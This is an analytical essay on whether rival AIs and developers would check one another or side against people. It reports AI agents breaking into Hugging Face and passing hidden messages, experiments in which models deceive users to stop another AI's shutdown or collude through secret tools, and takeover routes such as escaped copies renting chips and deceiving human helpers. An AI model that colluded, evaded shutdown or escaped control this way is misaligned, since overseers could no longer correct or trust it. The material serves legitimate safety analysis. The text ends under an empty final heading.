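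Observers disagree about how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3's success. Thezvi thinks it clearly played a part but accounts for nothing close to all of it, while Interconnects' *Kimi K3* argues that its contribution was relatively small at most. If Interconnects is right, Chinese developers would stay fairly close behind even if American companies prevented all distillation of their models, and the balance of power would be more stable than it looks.

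Rivals can also figure out a new method from what the leader publishes. A small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several competitors had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing the first one. Researchers who change jobs also carry ideas with them, but they move to the leader as well as away from it, and the richest companies can pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

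Even a rival that understood a new method on the day it came out might need about three months to train a model that used it. That delay would leave the leader about 1.2 times as capable as the rival if capability doubles every year, but 8 times as capable if it doubles every month. More efficient software might shorten training, but unless copying speeds up as much as research does, it does less to stop the leader from pulling ahead in a rapid takeoff than in a gradual one.

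The leader can also make copying harder by keeping its best models in-house, because rivals can't distil a model they can't use. Spying may get harder too. A commenter on Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AIs do the research, no human employees will know the important secrets, so nobody can bribe or recruit them. The commenter thinks a head start of years, or perhaps only months, could then let even a small country outgrow the rest, provided nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. The argument assumes the leader can stop its AIs from leaking secrets, which is less certain given the agents that left each other unauthorised messages inside OpenAI.

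Chips may widen the gap further. Epoch AI thinks the American lead over China is unlikely to shrink much in the two or three years after April 2026, because export controls limit China's access to chips and new chip factories take a long time to build. China can still smuggle chips or rent them abroad, and may later catch up in making them. Developers with the most chips can also run the most AI researchers. Epoch expects this advantage to grow, so the capability gap could widen even if the difference in chips stayed the same.

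A leader that needs many more chips than exist, however, needs other people's help to get them. Greenblatt and Mallen give the example of OpenAI selling AI labour to ASML, a Dutch company whose machines are essential for making advanced chips. The world would see how powerful OpenAI's AI was before it became able to take over, and ASML and the Dutch government would have a say in what happened next. Greenblatt and Mallen guess that, if AIs surpass the best human experts before 2040, there is about a 60% chance that developers will reach takeover capability without first using AI to raise chip production to at least ten times its trend. Suppliers would then have much less influence. A rapid takeoff makes this outcome more likely because factories take so long to build.

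### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country could also become dominant without fighting anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers an economy that uses its output to make more AIs and robots, which then produce more output. Its growth rate rises in proportion to its size, so a small lead becomes enormous. If one such economy starts out twice as large as another, and the two don't trade or copy from each other, the larger will be six times the size of the smaller by the time the larger has grown fivefold.

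Trade weakens this argument, because economies that trade grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so other countries would together outgrow it if they had the same AI and traded freely. A country or alliance would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Forethought thinks that is possible. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%.

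Forethought finds copying the most convincing obstacle to the leader pulling far ahead. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American AI companies would compete to sell them AI. A German factory might build advanced robots under the direction of an American AI, but the robots would still be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop American companies from making very profitable sales. Forethought thinks this is more likely if a small group seized power, or if America and its allies were trying to leave authoritarian countries behind.

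A single company would have to move much faster. It would need to monopolize the best AI and then build up more physical capital, such as factories and robots, than the rest of the world combined. In Forethought's example, a company with $1 trillion of capital doubles it every month for nine months, reaching $512 trillion against about $400 trillion for everyone else. Forethought initially thought this was unlikely because it expected physical capital to double only about once a year after human-level AI. It later decided that AI that had already gone through a software intelligence explosion might make it possible. At one doubling a year, the company would need almost nine years, which would give a rival plenty of time to end its monopoly.

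### Whether defenders can keep pace

Rivals might not have to match the leader if defence is easier than attack. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, criticises the *AI 2027* scenario for letting the leading AI gain enormous powers while everyone else's capabilities stay the same. In one of its endings, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin points out that people in the same story could have cured ageing by then. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories, the second-strongest can put sensors, air filters and germ-killing lamps in buildings.

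He roughly estimates that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immune systems by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, enough to stop even measles. He thinks a high chance that an attack would partly fail could be enough to deter an AI that already had a lot to lose, though he doesn't promise humans a clean victory.

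Buterin's argument works only if local authorities control their own defences and the leading AI can't hack them all at once or persuade people that they don't need any. He also accepts that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even partly keeps up. He therefore wants AI technology to spread widely, and thinks that an American race to beat China adds to the danger.

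Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, replied in the comments on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that by 2028 the leading companies would have bought, merged with or crushed their competitors, so there might be no independent second-strongest AI. He thought even a six-month lead would probably be too big for defenders, though he would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Davidson replied that six months seemed fine, because building large-scale physical infrastructure and taking over would take years.

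The formula shows why a three-month lead and a six-month lead might have such different outcomes. If capability doubles every month, a three-month lead is an 8-fold gap in capability and a six-month lead is a 64-fold gap. But Davidson has a point about physical construction, because if an AI needed three years to build an army of robots, a rival six months behind would reach the AI's original level with two and a half years left to prepare. If the AI could win by hacking or persuasion, which need no factories, the defenders might have no time to prepare. The two disagree about how a takeover would happen as much as about how close rivals need to be.

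People may not build a defence even if they have the technology for it. Yudkowsky asked in the same discussion why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions caused by AI. Another commenter, Abram Demski, noted that people would rely on AIs to develop most of the defences, so Buterin's plan needs many more independent AIs than the scenario contains.

### Hugging Face's defence

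The July break-in at Hugging Face is a small real example of a victim using a rival developer's AI to defend itself. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models. The providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own computers. This also kept the attack records, and the credentials in them, inside the company.

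AISI found that GLM-5.2 was 4 to 7 months behind the strongest models at hacking. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that it was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.2 was still useful against OpenAI's stronger, unreleased model, as Buterin would expect. This was partly because Hugging Face controlled the systems under attack and could cancel passwords and rebuild machines.

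But GLM-5.2 did this work after the agents had broken in, so it sped up the investigation but did not prevent the attack. Attackers can use open-weight models too. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the newer GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. It also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

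A hospital would also struggle to run the best open models. Mozilla's setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips. In September, the best open model was only three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index. The best open model that fits on a single server was ten points behind, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points behind. Most victims would have to defend themselves with one of those smaller models, or hope that a provider's filters let their requests through.

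## Whether rival AIs would check each other or side against people

Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in because GLM-5.2 did what the company asked. If the model had covered for OpenAI's agents instead, its skill would have made things worse. The balance-of-power objection therefore needs more than a small capability gap between developers. It also needs enough of the other AIs to side with people when one AI turns on them.

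Suppose that five developers have equally capable AIs, each with a strength of 20, and that people without AI have a strength of 30. The numbers are invented.

| AIs that attack | Attacking strength | Defending strength if the other AIs help people | Defending strength if the other AIs stay out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 110 | 30 |
| 2 | 40 | 90 | 30 |
| 3 | 60 | 70 | 30 |
| 4 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
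| 5 | 100 | 30 | 30 |

Every row assumes that no developer is ahead of the others. The balance-of-power objection assumes the first row, while Karnofsky's reply assumes the last. If the other AIs stay neutral, two attackers are enough to succeed.

### What could bring AIs together

Many of the world's AIs may be copies of one model, and copies that want the same thing have little reason to fight. Hubinger also expects the same goals to carry over from one model to the next, because he thinks further training would leave most of them in place. His critic answered that even identical systems can clash if each wants something for itself, as people do. For example, two copies that each wanted to keep their own chips running would have a reason to fight, though Hubinger thinks they would settle such disputes fairly easily.

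AIs with different goals could still gain from a deal to overpower people. Suppose two AIs each want control of the world's resources, and people will shut both down if neither acts. Control is worth 1 to each AI, and any other outcome is worth 0. If they overpower people together and then toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5, which is better than being shut down. The deal would offer them no gain only if each hated the other's victory as much as it valued its own. Losing the toss would then be worth −1 and the deal would be worth 0 on average, but few pairs of goals are that opposed.

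One participant in an online debate argued that alliances between AIs against people would be temporary, because sooner or later one AI would be strong enough to turn on the other. That is probably true, but it would not help people who had already lost. The participant also pointed out that while people still have power, an AI could just as well ally with them against its rival. Yudkowsky doubts this because he thinks very capable AIs could predict each other well enough to know which of them would keep a bargain, but people could not predict AIs well enough to join such bargains. He adds that if people did understand AIs that well, they could simply build one they knew would cooperate with them.

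AIs can also fail together without colluding. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* describes how one unusual situation can make every copy of a model commit the same mistake at once. Someone who asked several copies to check a piece of work would see them all confidently agree, just as they would if they were right. An attacking AI that knew of such a flaw could get past all the copies guarding against it, even if none of them wanted to help.

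### Why one honest AI might be enough

A conspiracy can fail if a single member reports it. Suppose each AI in a plot has a 10% chance of telling people about it, and each decides independently. With three AIs, the plot stays secret 73% of the time (0.9³), and with 20, only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). But if the 20 are copies that all reach the same decision, the plot stays secret 90% of the time, as if there were only one AI. People's protection therefore depends on the number of independent decisions, which may be far smaller than the number of AIs. In July, none of OpenAI's hundreds of agents alerted a human.

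Separate ownership makes AIs more likely to check each other, because different owners tend to give their AIs different training, instructions and information. People could also reward AIs for reporting each other. If people would shut down every AI that kept quiet about a plot, each AI in the plot would have to worry that another would report it first. But the reward has to be worth more to the AI than what it would gain from a successful takeover, and people must still be able to deliver it. Both conditions get harder to meet as AIs become stronger relative to people.

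### Drexler's case that people can prevent collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that people could safely get help from superintelligent systems without trusting any one of them. He lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder:

| Easier | Harder |
|---|---|
| Few AIs | Many AIs |
| A plot can succeed with only some of them | A plot fails unless all take part |
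| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposing goals |
| Any AI can communicate with any other | Information passes only through a few limited channels |
| The same AIs meet repeatedly and see what the others do | Each decision is made once, with little view of the others |
| All of them know these facts | They don't share the knowledge they would need to plot |

Drexler thinks developers have practical reasons to choose the right-hand column anyway, because several different systems produce better proposals than one and independent critics catch more mistakes. In his design, some AIs compete to propose plans and others compete to find problems with them. People choose a plan, specialised AIs carry out its steps, and further AIs monitor the work and report to people.

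Yudkowsky thinks it is hopeless to try to keep AIs much smarter than people from colluding. If 20 of them would all do better by cooperating, he sees a certain hubris in expecting a human arrangement to stop them. Drexler replied that ruling out a promising approach takes something like a theorem, not general remarks about smart entities. He claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so showing that one fails doesn't refute him.

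Other readers objected that copies may cooperate because each expects the others to do as it does, and that it is hard to limit communication between models that work on the internet. Drexler would count a group of copies as one source of advice and keep them from sharing new information or a clock, which they would need to time a joint action. Another researcher found his case convincing for large, carefully designed groups but thought two superintelligent AIs in an unrestricted contest would almost certainly collude.

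Drexler's argument gives more support to the idea that a careful developer can make its AIs check each other than to the balance-of-power objection. A developer can decide which of its own AIs check which others, but nobody sets the conditions for all the world's AIs. Many of those AIs are copies of a few models, they meet repeatedly, and they can often communicate freely. Even inside a company the design can fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be separate, left each other messages.

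### Experiments on cooperation between AIs

Since early 2026, several groups of researchers have tested whether AIs help each other at people's expense. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), a team led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song studied eight models from American and Chinese developers. The models worked on assigned tasks in settings where another AI faced shutdown, and they learned how that AI had treated them before. All eight protected the other AI at least some of the time without being asked, for instance by misleading the user or interfering with the shutdown, and in one setting the rate reached 99%. They did so more for AIs that had cooperated with them, but also for some that had not.

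Results like these can depend on the instructions. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) cites Google DeepMind research suggesting that earlier reports of AIs blackmailing people to avoid shutdown came largely from prompts that stressed how important the AI's goal was. Song told Fortune that her team's prompts did not mention protecting the other AI. However, the documents did tell the models about their relationship with it, so the models may have been acting out a story about loyal colleagues. Saving one AI from shutdown is also a much smaller step than joining a takeover, but an AI that will deceive its user to protect another AI would be poorly suited to guarding people against other AIs.

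Competition doesn't reliably stop AIs from colluding either. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), researchers offered competing agents a tool for colluding in secret, and most of the models accepted it. One model refused every time under some wordings of the offer and accepted every time under another, so its refusals are weak evidence of how it would respond to an offer the researchers didn't test.

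*Colosseum* (2026) reports a weaker result. Researchers gave two agents in a cooperative group a private channel but no instruction to misuse it. The pair gained some advantage with 58% of the models tested, and with 79% when the researchers told the pair to maximise their joint reward. But any advantage above zero counted, and about half the models could score above zero by chance. When the pair had no such instruction, AI judges saw a clear increase in collusion with only 11% of the models. The researchers take the gap between the 58% and the 11% as evidence of hidden collusion, but it could also mean that there was little collusion.

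AIs can also stop checking each other without wanting to help each other. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which two agents each do a task and then accept or reject the other's work, for ten rounds. An agent may accept only after receiving the other's complete work log. But a log typically has 3,000 to 17,000 characters and the agents can send each other only about 1,000, so they should always reject. After each round they learn whether the work was correct, and they earn 10 points for each verdict that matched the work's actual correctness.

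If the work is correct with probability p, accepting it unseen earns 10p points on average and rejecting it earns 10(1 − p). The work was correct 87% of the time, so an agent could expect 8.7 points for breaking the rule and 1.3 for following it. In earlier research with the same game, agents started accepting each other's work without the log in 93.6% of runs across ten models. They never did so in the first round but learned to later, and they explained why in private notes. One wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing."

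Luo and colleagues then retrained an open-weight model in fewer than 200 runs of the game, rewarding it for following the evidence rather than for guessing correctly. The share of rounds in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%, with no detectable loss in task ability. A retrained agent also kept refusing when paired with one that had not been retrained and accepted everything, so one retrained agent was enough to prevent mutual approval.

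This is the most encouraging of the experiments, but a computer could easily tell whether the log had arrived, and there is no test that simple for whether one AI has honestly reviewed another's research or military advice. The agents also weren't trying to hide anything from their trainers, whereas an AI that wanted to protect other AIs might follow the rule during training and break it later.

### What speed changes

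A rapid takeoff could leave very few independent decisions by AIs about whether to side against people. If capability doubles every month, AIs three months behind the leader are only an eighth as capable, so most of the world's advanced AI work might come from copies of one company's model. Other developers' AIs might be loyal to people but too weak to matter. People would also have less time to check the work themselves and would need AIs to check it, and the only AIs good enough might be more copies of the same model.

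Takeoff speed also affects how long getting AIs to check each other would remain useful. Yudkowsky accepts that people might get fairly weak AIs to oppose each other, but asks what those AIs could do to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler would use the weaker AIs to design and help build defences before the stronger ones arrived. He thinks AIs with limited, well-defined tasks could do this quickly, but factory capacity would still limit how much they could build in six months.

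In a gradual takeoff, more developers would probably have capable AIs, and those AIs might differ more from each other. Researchers would have time to find out which AIs collude, retrain them and test them again. But AIs from rival companies could also build up a long record of cooperation over years of working together. In Luo's game, agents started approving each other's work only after repeated dealings, and Song's models did more for AIs that had cooperated with them before.

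Better AIs make careless approval more tempting, whatever the pace. A trainer could try to prevent it by adding an extra penalty for accepting bad work. Luo and colleagues show that, when right and wrong verdicts otherwise earn +1 and −1, the extra penalty has to be larger than

(4p − 2) ÷ (1 − p)

This is about 11 when the other AI is right 87% of the time and 196 when it is right 99% of the time. If AIs improved that much in a few months, a penalty that used to work could become far too small before anyone noticed.

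### AIs that oppose each other while people lose influence

People could also lose control while AIs stay rivals. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, describes several such scenarios in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). He uses the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that continues no matter who carries out its steps, as a group keeps walking to a restaurant if one person wanders off.

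In his slow story, companies buy software that can do most of a manager's job. Those that automate more make faster deals, so the others have to follow. The automated companies start trading mainly with each other and eventually need no outside suppliers. They sell people cheap, excellent goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that they do harm. Countries with strict rules fall behind those with loose ones. By the time people are sure that the companies' goals are bad for humans, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies gradually use up or destroy the farmland, water and air that people need to live. The outcome is the same whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first.

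In the fast version of one of Critch's stories, which takes a couple of years, automated organisations do business with nearly every major company by day 150. Three of them later begin covering the Earth with factories. To avoid a war, they divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors, and each fortifies its own against the other two. The balance of power between the AIs holds, but people still die out. In another story, two countries set up automatic retaliation to deter each other, and a false alarm starts a war that kills everyone. Critch thinks such processes can arise at any speed, although a slower war would give people more chances to make peace.

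Christiano objected that these companies don't seem to be doing what their owners want. If an AI chief executive served the shareholders, it could tell the board where things were heading and help look for a way out. He also thought a company could go on serving human wishes while losing very little efficiency. Critch replied that each board would tell its AI to stop consulting it, because consultation was slowing the company down. Every board would prefer that they all slowed down, but none would want to do it alone.

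They disagree mainly about how much a company loses by waiting for people, which depends on how fast AI is improving. A board that takes a month to approve a plan sets its company back a month at today's pace. If rivals' AIs are improving ten times as fast, the same delay sets it back by what used to be ten months of progress. The pressure Critch describes would therefore be stronger in a rapid takeoff, though there would be less time to automate whole industries.

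*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control even if AI improves in small steps and AIs never coordinate to seize power. Economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because they need people. Wages make up about 60% of American national income, and workers influence what companies produce by spending them. Governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers, who might refuse an order. If AIs do the work and staff the security forces, and taxes on their profits fund the government, governments and companies will have much less reason to care what people want.

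Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state may not keep companies in check, and voters may not keep the state in check, because influence can work in either direction. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its wealth to shape laws and public attitudes. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. If the state taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost their job, people no longer depend on the companies, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

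Davidson is not convinced that everyone would lose power. He points out in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would still own the companies and could have AIs invest for them. If AIs earned wages, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give the money to people. Most people might lose their influence, but he can't see why presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose theirs if they had honest AI advisers to warn them. He thinks these leaders could probably agree on a way to avoid it because there would be so few of them. He guesses that a future in which AIs do as they're told and all humans still lose power is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among a few people.

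Davidson thinks that people could use AI to help them deal with a gradual problem as it appeared. Another reader of the paper expected people to ask AIs for advice and change course if the AIs foresaw a total loss of human power. One reply was that leaders have less freedom than this assumes, because they also have to serve the institutions they lead. An AI adviser might recognise that the government needed radical reform and still decline to help, since it worked under that government's rules. Davidson does describe a version of the problem that he finds more plausible than he expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete in several parts of the world, and the people who hand over most to slightly untrustworthy AIs get ahead. They then adopt beliefs that justify this, and come to prefer AIs that play down the danger.

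In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for including many ways in which one loss of influence leads to the next, but leaving out reactions that could slow or reverse the process, such as protests and political movements. He suggests that the greatest disruption could come from people's response to the AI they expect, before it arrives. Most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, which gives his criticism some support, but that opinion has not yet led to a federal law. A gradual takeoff would give such opposition more time to organise. It would also give governments time to automate their police and armies, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to make protest less effective. Opponents would therefore have the best chance early on, while governments still needed human soldiers, officials and taxpayers.

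## How much it matters that AI has no body

Even an AI far ahead of every rival would be a program running on machines that people built and maintain. People who object that AI has no body conclude from this that AIs can't do serious harm without bodies and can't survive without people. The conclusion about harm is weak however fast AI improves. AIs' need for people is a better protection, and it may hold up better in a rapid takeoff than in a gradual one.

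### How AIs could act on the physical world

OpenAI's agents did not need a body to break into Hugging Face. The attackers who reached Colonial Pipeline's billing systems in 2021 also worked through computers, and drivers still ran short of fuel.

Karnofsky answers this objection by arguing that AIs could earn money, recruit human allies and operate machines remotely. In an appendix to his Cold Takes essay, he adds that they could get help by deceiving or threatening people, and that a building full of servers rented in an ally's name would look to the authorities like any other business. AIs inside a company could pretend to work for it while using its servers for themselves. If armed forces had put AIs in charge of drones, those AIs might defend territory or make a deal with a government for protection. He compares a well-defended base to a small country that others would rather not attack.

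As long as anyone can rent chips, a single escaped AI could make a few copies of itself, earn money and rent more chips, even if people had kept the number of AIs low.

Criminals already use several of these methods, so AIs plausibly could too, but it is harder to believe that AIs could gain enough strength this way to defeat armies without anyone noticing. A helper might go to the police, or a bank might freeze the money. AIs could reduce the risk of exposure by not telling helpers whom they were working for, but they would still rely on people, or on machines that people maintain.

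### Karnofsky's count of copies

These methods would be more dangerous with a huge number of AIs behind them. Karnofsky estimated that number by assuming that a developer would need 10^30 operations of computing to train the first AI able to do any remote job, and that each copy would then need 10^14 operations a second to run. The chips that trained the AI could therefore run it for:

10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

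That is enough for 300 million copies to work for a year each, which Karnofsky put at 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

The training figure now looks too high. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. If the first AI able to do any remote job needed no more than that, the same calculation would give only about 30,000 copies running for a year.

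Karnofsky also assumed that the developer could keep using all the computing power it had used for training. A commenter asked what would happen if training had used up 99% of the budget. Karnofsky replied that once the AI had proved valuable, its developer could probably raise at least as much money again to run it. The question matters less now, because the leading developers already have many more chips for serving customers and doing research.

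It therefore makes more sense to start from the chips a developer has. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest AI data centre, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. If its chips can do about 10^15 operations a second per kilowatt, roughly the peak speed of recent chips, it could run nearly ten million copies at Karnofsky's figure of 10^14 operations a second each. The real number would be lower, since chips rarely run at full speed. The 10^14 figure is also doubtful, because today's models often do better work by reasoning for longer, so the same chips can run many copies that reason briefly or fewer that reason at length.

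Karnofsky's argument depends on AIs rivalling humanity in number. Ten million tireless experts would be formidable, but they would be too few, so they would have to be better than people or multiply quickly. Software progress could help with both. In a rapid takeoff, AIs might need only weeks or months to make their software ten times as efficient, which would let the same data centre run a hundred million copies.

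### What AIs need people for

AIs can copy themselves inside a data centre without being able to repair its cooling pumps. In a post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself if every human suddenly died. It would include the AIs, their chips, and the power plants, factories and robots that support them. The table sorts the work that people do to keep AIs running by how soon the AIs would be affected if it stopped. The times are rough guesses.

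| Work | Who does it now | When AIs would miss them |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | People who run and repair power plants and the grid | Within hours or weeks |
| Data centre repair | Technicians who replace chips, pumps and cables | Within months |
| Chip making | Miners, chip-plant staff and the makers of their machines | After several years, as old chips fail |
| Construction | Builders of power plants, factories and data centres | When the AIs wanted to grow |

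AIs that only wanted to keep running for a few years would need far fewer robots than AIs that wanted to grow. They would need to keep the power on and the machines working, but they could put off making chips.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree widely about when AIs could do all of this. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

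Lee is pessimistic partly because he was too optimistic before. He once visited a company whose small wheeled robots delivered lunches on a university campus, and wrote that such robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company had grown a lot, but the robots still weren't everywhere. He thinks humanoid robots have a harder job. Human hands are full of touch sensors, and human bodies can work for decades and heal when they are cut. However clever its AI, a robot isn't much use if it has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out.

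Cotra thinks robots' main weakness is the AI that controls them. If so, the better AI that takeoff would produce could make existing robots much more useful. The problems Lee sees with hands and motors would take longer to fix, because that requires designing, testing and mass-producing better parts.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. His reason is that thousands of workers know things like which setting stops a particular machine from failing. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AIs on much of this work, because automating it is profitable, and that the AIs will also be good at learning by trial and error.

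Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AIs. A fall in that number would matter well before it reached zero, because if AIs needed only a few thousand people, they could look for volunteers or force people to help. Cotra suggests that these workers could wear cameras and earpieces while AIs told them what to do, so they wouldn't need to be experts. Lee doubts that so few people could be enough, because the work is spread around the world. For example, someone has to be in Chile to fix a machine at a mine there.

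Cotra thinks AIs could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while people still did essential physical work. Human rulers have always depended on the people they ruled. AIs that need people have a strong reason not to kill everyone, but they could still take away people's power to decide anything important. To prevent that, enough workers would have to refuse to cooperate at the same time, and workers who cut off the AIs' electricity might also lose their own.

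### How many robots there are and what they can do

According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026), 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, 9% more than the year before. Most, such as welding arms, do one job in one place. At 9% growth a year, the total would double in about eight years.

Humanoid robots are more relevant to replacing people, because they can work in buildings and use tools designed for human bodies. Counts of them differ widely. The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* reports the IFR's count of 7,000 sales in 2025, which covers only industrial and professional use. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). But Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments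 top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, cites a Chinese industry body that counted more than 40,000 from China alone in six months.

| Robots | Number | Period | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use | 5 million | 2025 | IFR |
| Industrial robots installed | More than 600,000 | 2025 | IFR |
| Professional service robots sold | Almost 250,000 | 2025 | IFR |
| Humanoids sold for industrial and professional use | About 7,000 | 2025 | IFR |
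| Humanoids shipped worldwide | More than 38,000 | January–September 2026 | Counterpoint |
| Humanoids shipped from China | More than 40,000 | January–June 2026 | Chinese industry body |

Even the highest count includes many robots that do no useful physical work. The IFR says that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies that used them to collect training data. Counterpoint found that most of the growth in 2026 came from robots serving the public in places such as theme parks and shops, while factories and warehouses were still running trials.

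Factory robots have narrow jobs. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* describes an eleven-month trial at a BMW plant in South Carolina, in which a humanoid robot loaded 90,000 metal parts. It did only this task, in an area BMW had prepared for it, and worked for about 1,250 of the roughly 8,000 hours in those months, loading a part about every 50 seconds. Humanoids tend to slow down or stop when a part is different or something unexpected happens.

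At a Chinese factory that makes wheel bearings, humanoid robots take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part that a skilled worker loads in about 15, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. They succeed more than 98% of the time. At 98%, a robot would fail about once every half hour, and a person would have to sort it out. If there were no people, another robot would have to do it.

Some robots already do some factory tasks faster than workers. People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that one cut threads in the holes of seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with 18 for a worker. The figures come from companies that sell robots. But the head of one of those companies, Lou Lingtong, says that humanoids still can't run a whole production process without people. He expects companies to keep testing them on single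 tasks until 2028.

Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026) reports that Samsung wants all its factories to be fully or almost fully automated by 2030, with humanoids on the assembly lines and AI agents doing the foremen's work. But in May 2026 the International Federation of Robotics expected no mass use of humanoids as general factory helpers in the near or medium term.

A rough calculation gives an idea of how long it would take to replace people with robots, starting from current production. Suppose that AIs need 20 million people, that each robot can replace one, and that factories make 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their output every year. The cumulative total would pass 20 million in 2034. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 humanoids in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030 implies nearly as fast a growth rate. The 2034 date could be too early, because the calculation ignores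 breakdowns and today's humanoids can't replace most workers. It could also be too late, because the calculation assumes that nothing speeds up when AIs become good enough to design robots, run the factories and control the robots they make.

### How fast automated industry could grow

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes three stages that could follow. In the first, AIs direct human workers, which Forethought thinks could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers, and the robots and their factories could double in number about once a year using existing technology. In the third, very small machines build things almost atom by atom.

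During the stage of AI-directed human labour, industry could become ten times as productive while AIs still depended on people for nearly everything physical. This complicates the no-body objection, because people would be very valuable to AIs but might also be getting used to taking orders from them.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates the speed of the robot stage from American government tables of what 402 industries buy from each other. Today, building more factories is of limited use because there aren't enough workers to run them. If factories could also make the workers, the economy could put most of its output into growing. In a simplified economy with only one product, the fastest possible growth rate is:

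g = (1 − a) ÷ b

Here a is the share of output that the economy uses up on materials and on replacing worn-out machines, and b is the value of the machines it needs to make $1 of output a year. For example, if a is 0.5 and b is 0.7, g is about 0.71, and the economy doubles in about a year. Binder did the full calculation with real figures for each industry and also got a doubling time of about a year. It stayed well under two years when he allowed for construction time.

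Binder expects the first doubling to take longer, several years, because there are few robots today and not enough of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production could still rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years, as investors outbid other buyers for machinery and workers. He thinks factories might even hire more people during this boom.

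Binder assumes that AI able to do any remote job could also control a robot well, and that suitable robots would be cheap. A $30,000 robot that worked day and night in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Lou's company estimates that the robots it is testing now would take about 18 months to pay for themselves, or about 13 times as long. Better AI could close much of that gap, but not all of it, because the robots would still need frequent repairs.

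Binder is less worried about jobs that robots can't do. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. This is a good answer to doubts that the economy could grow so fast, but it doesn't address the objection that AIs need people, because production would still stop if people refused to do the remaining task.

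Cotra's later post on Planned Obsolescence illustrates this distinction with farming. Tractors and harvesters have made farms vastly more productive, but if people stopped farming, production would still fall to zero, as it would have a thousand years ago. She calls AIs "adequate" in an industry once they can produce anything there without people, however slowly. She thinks they may be close to this in AI research, but expects them to get there later in producing chips and power, after they have become much better researchers than people.

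### Why a rapid takeoff may leave people necessary for longer

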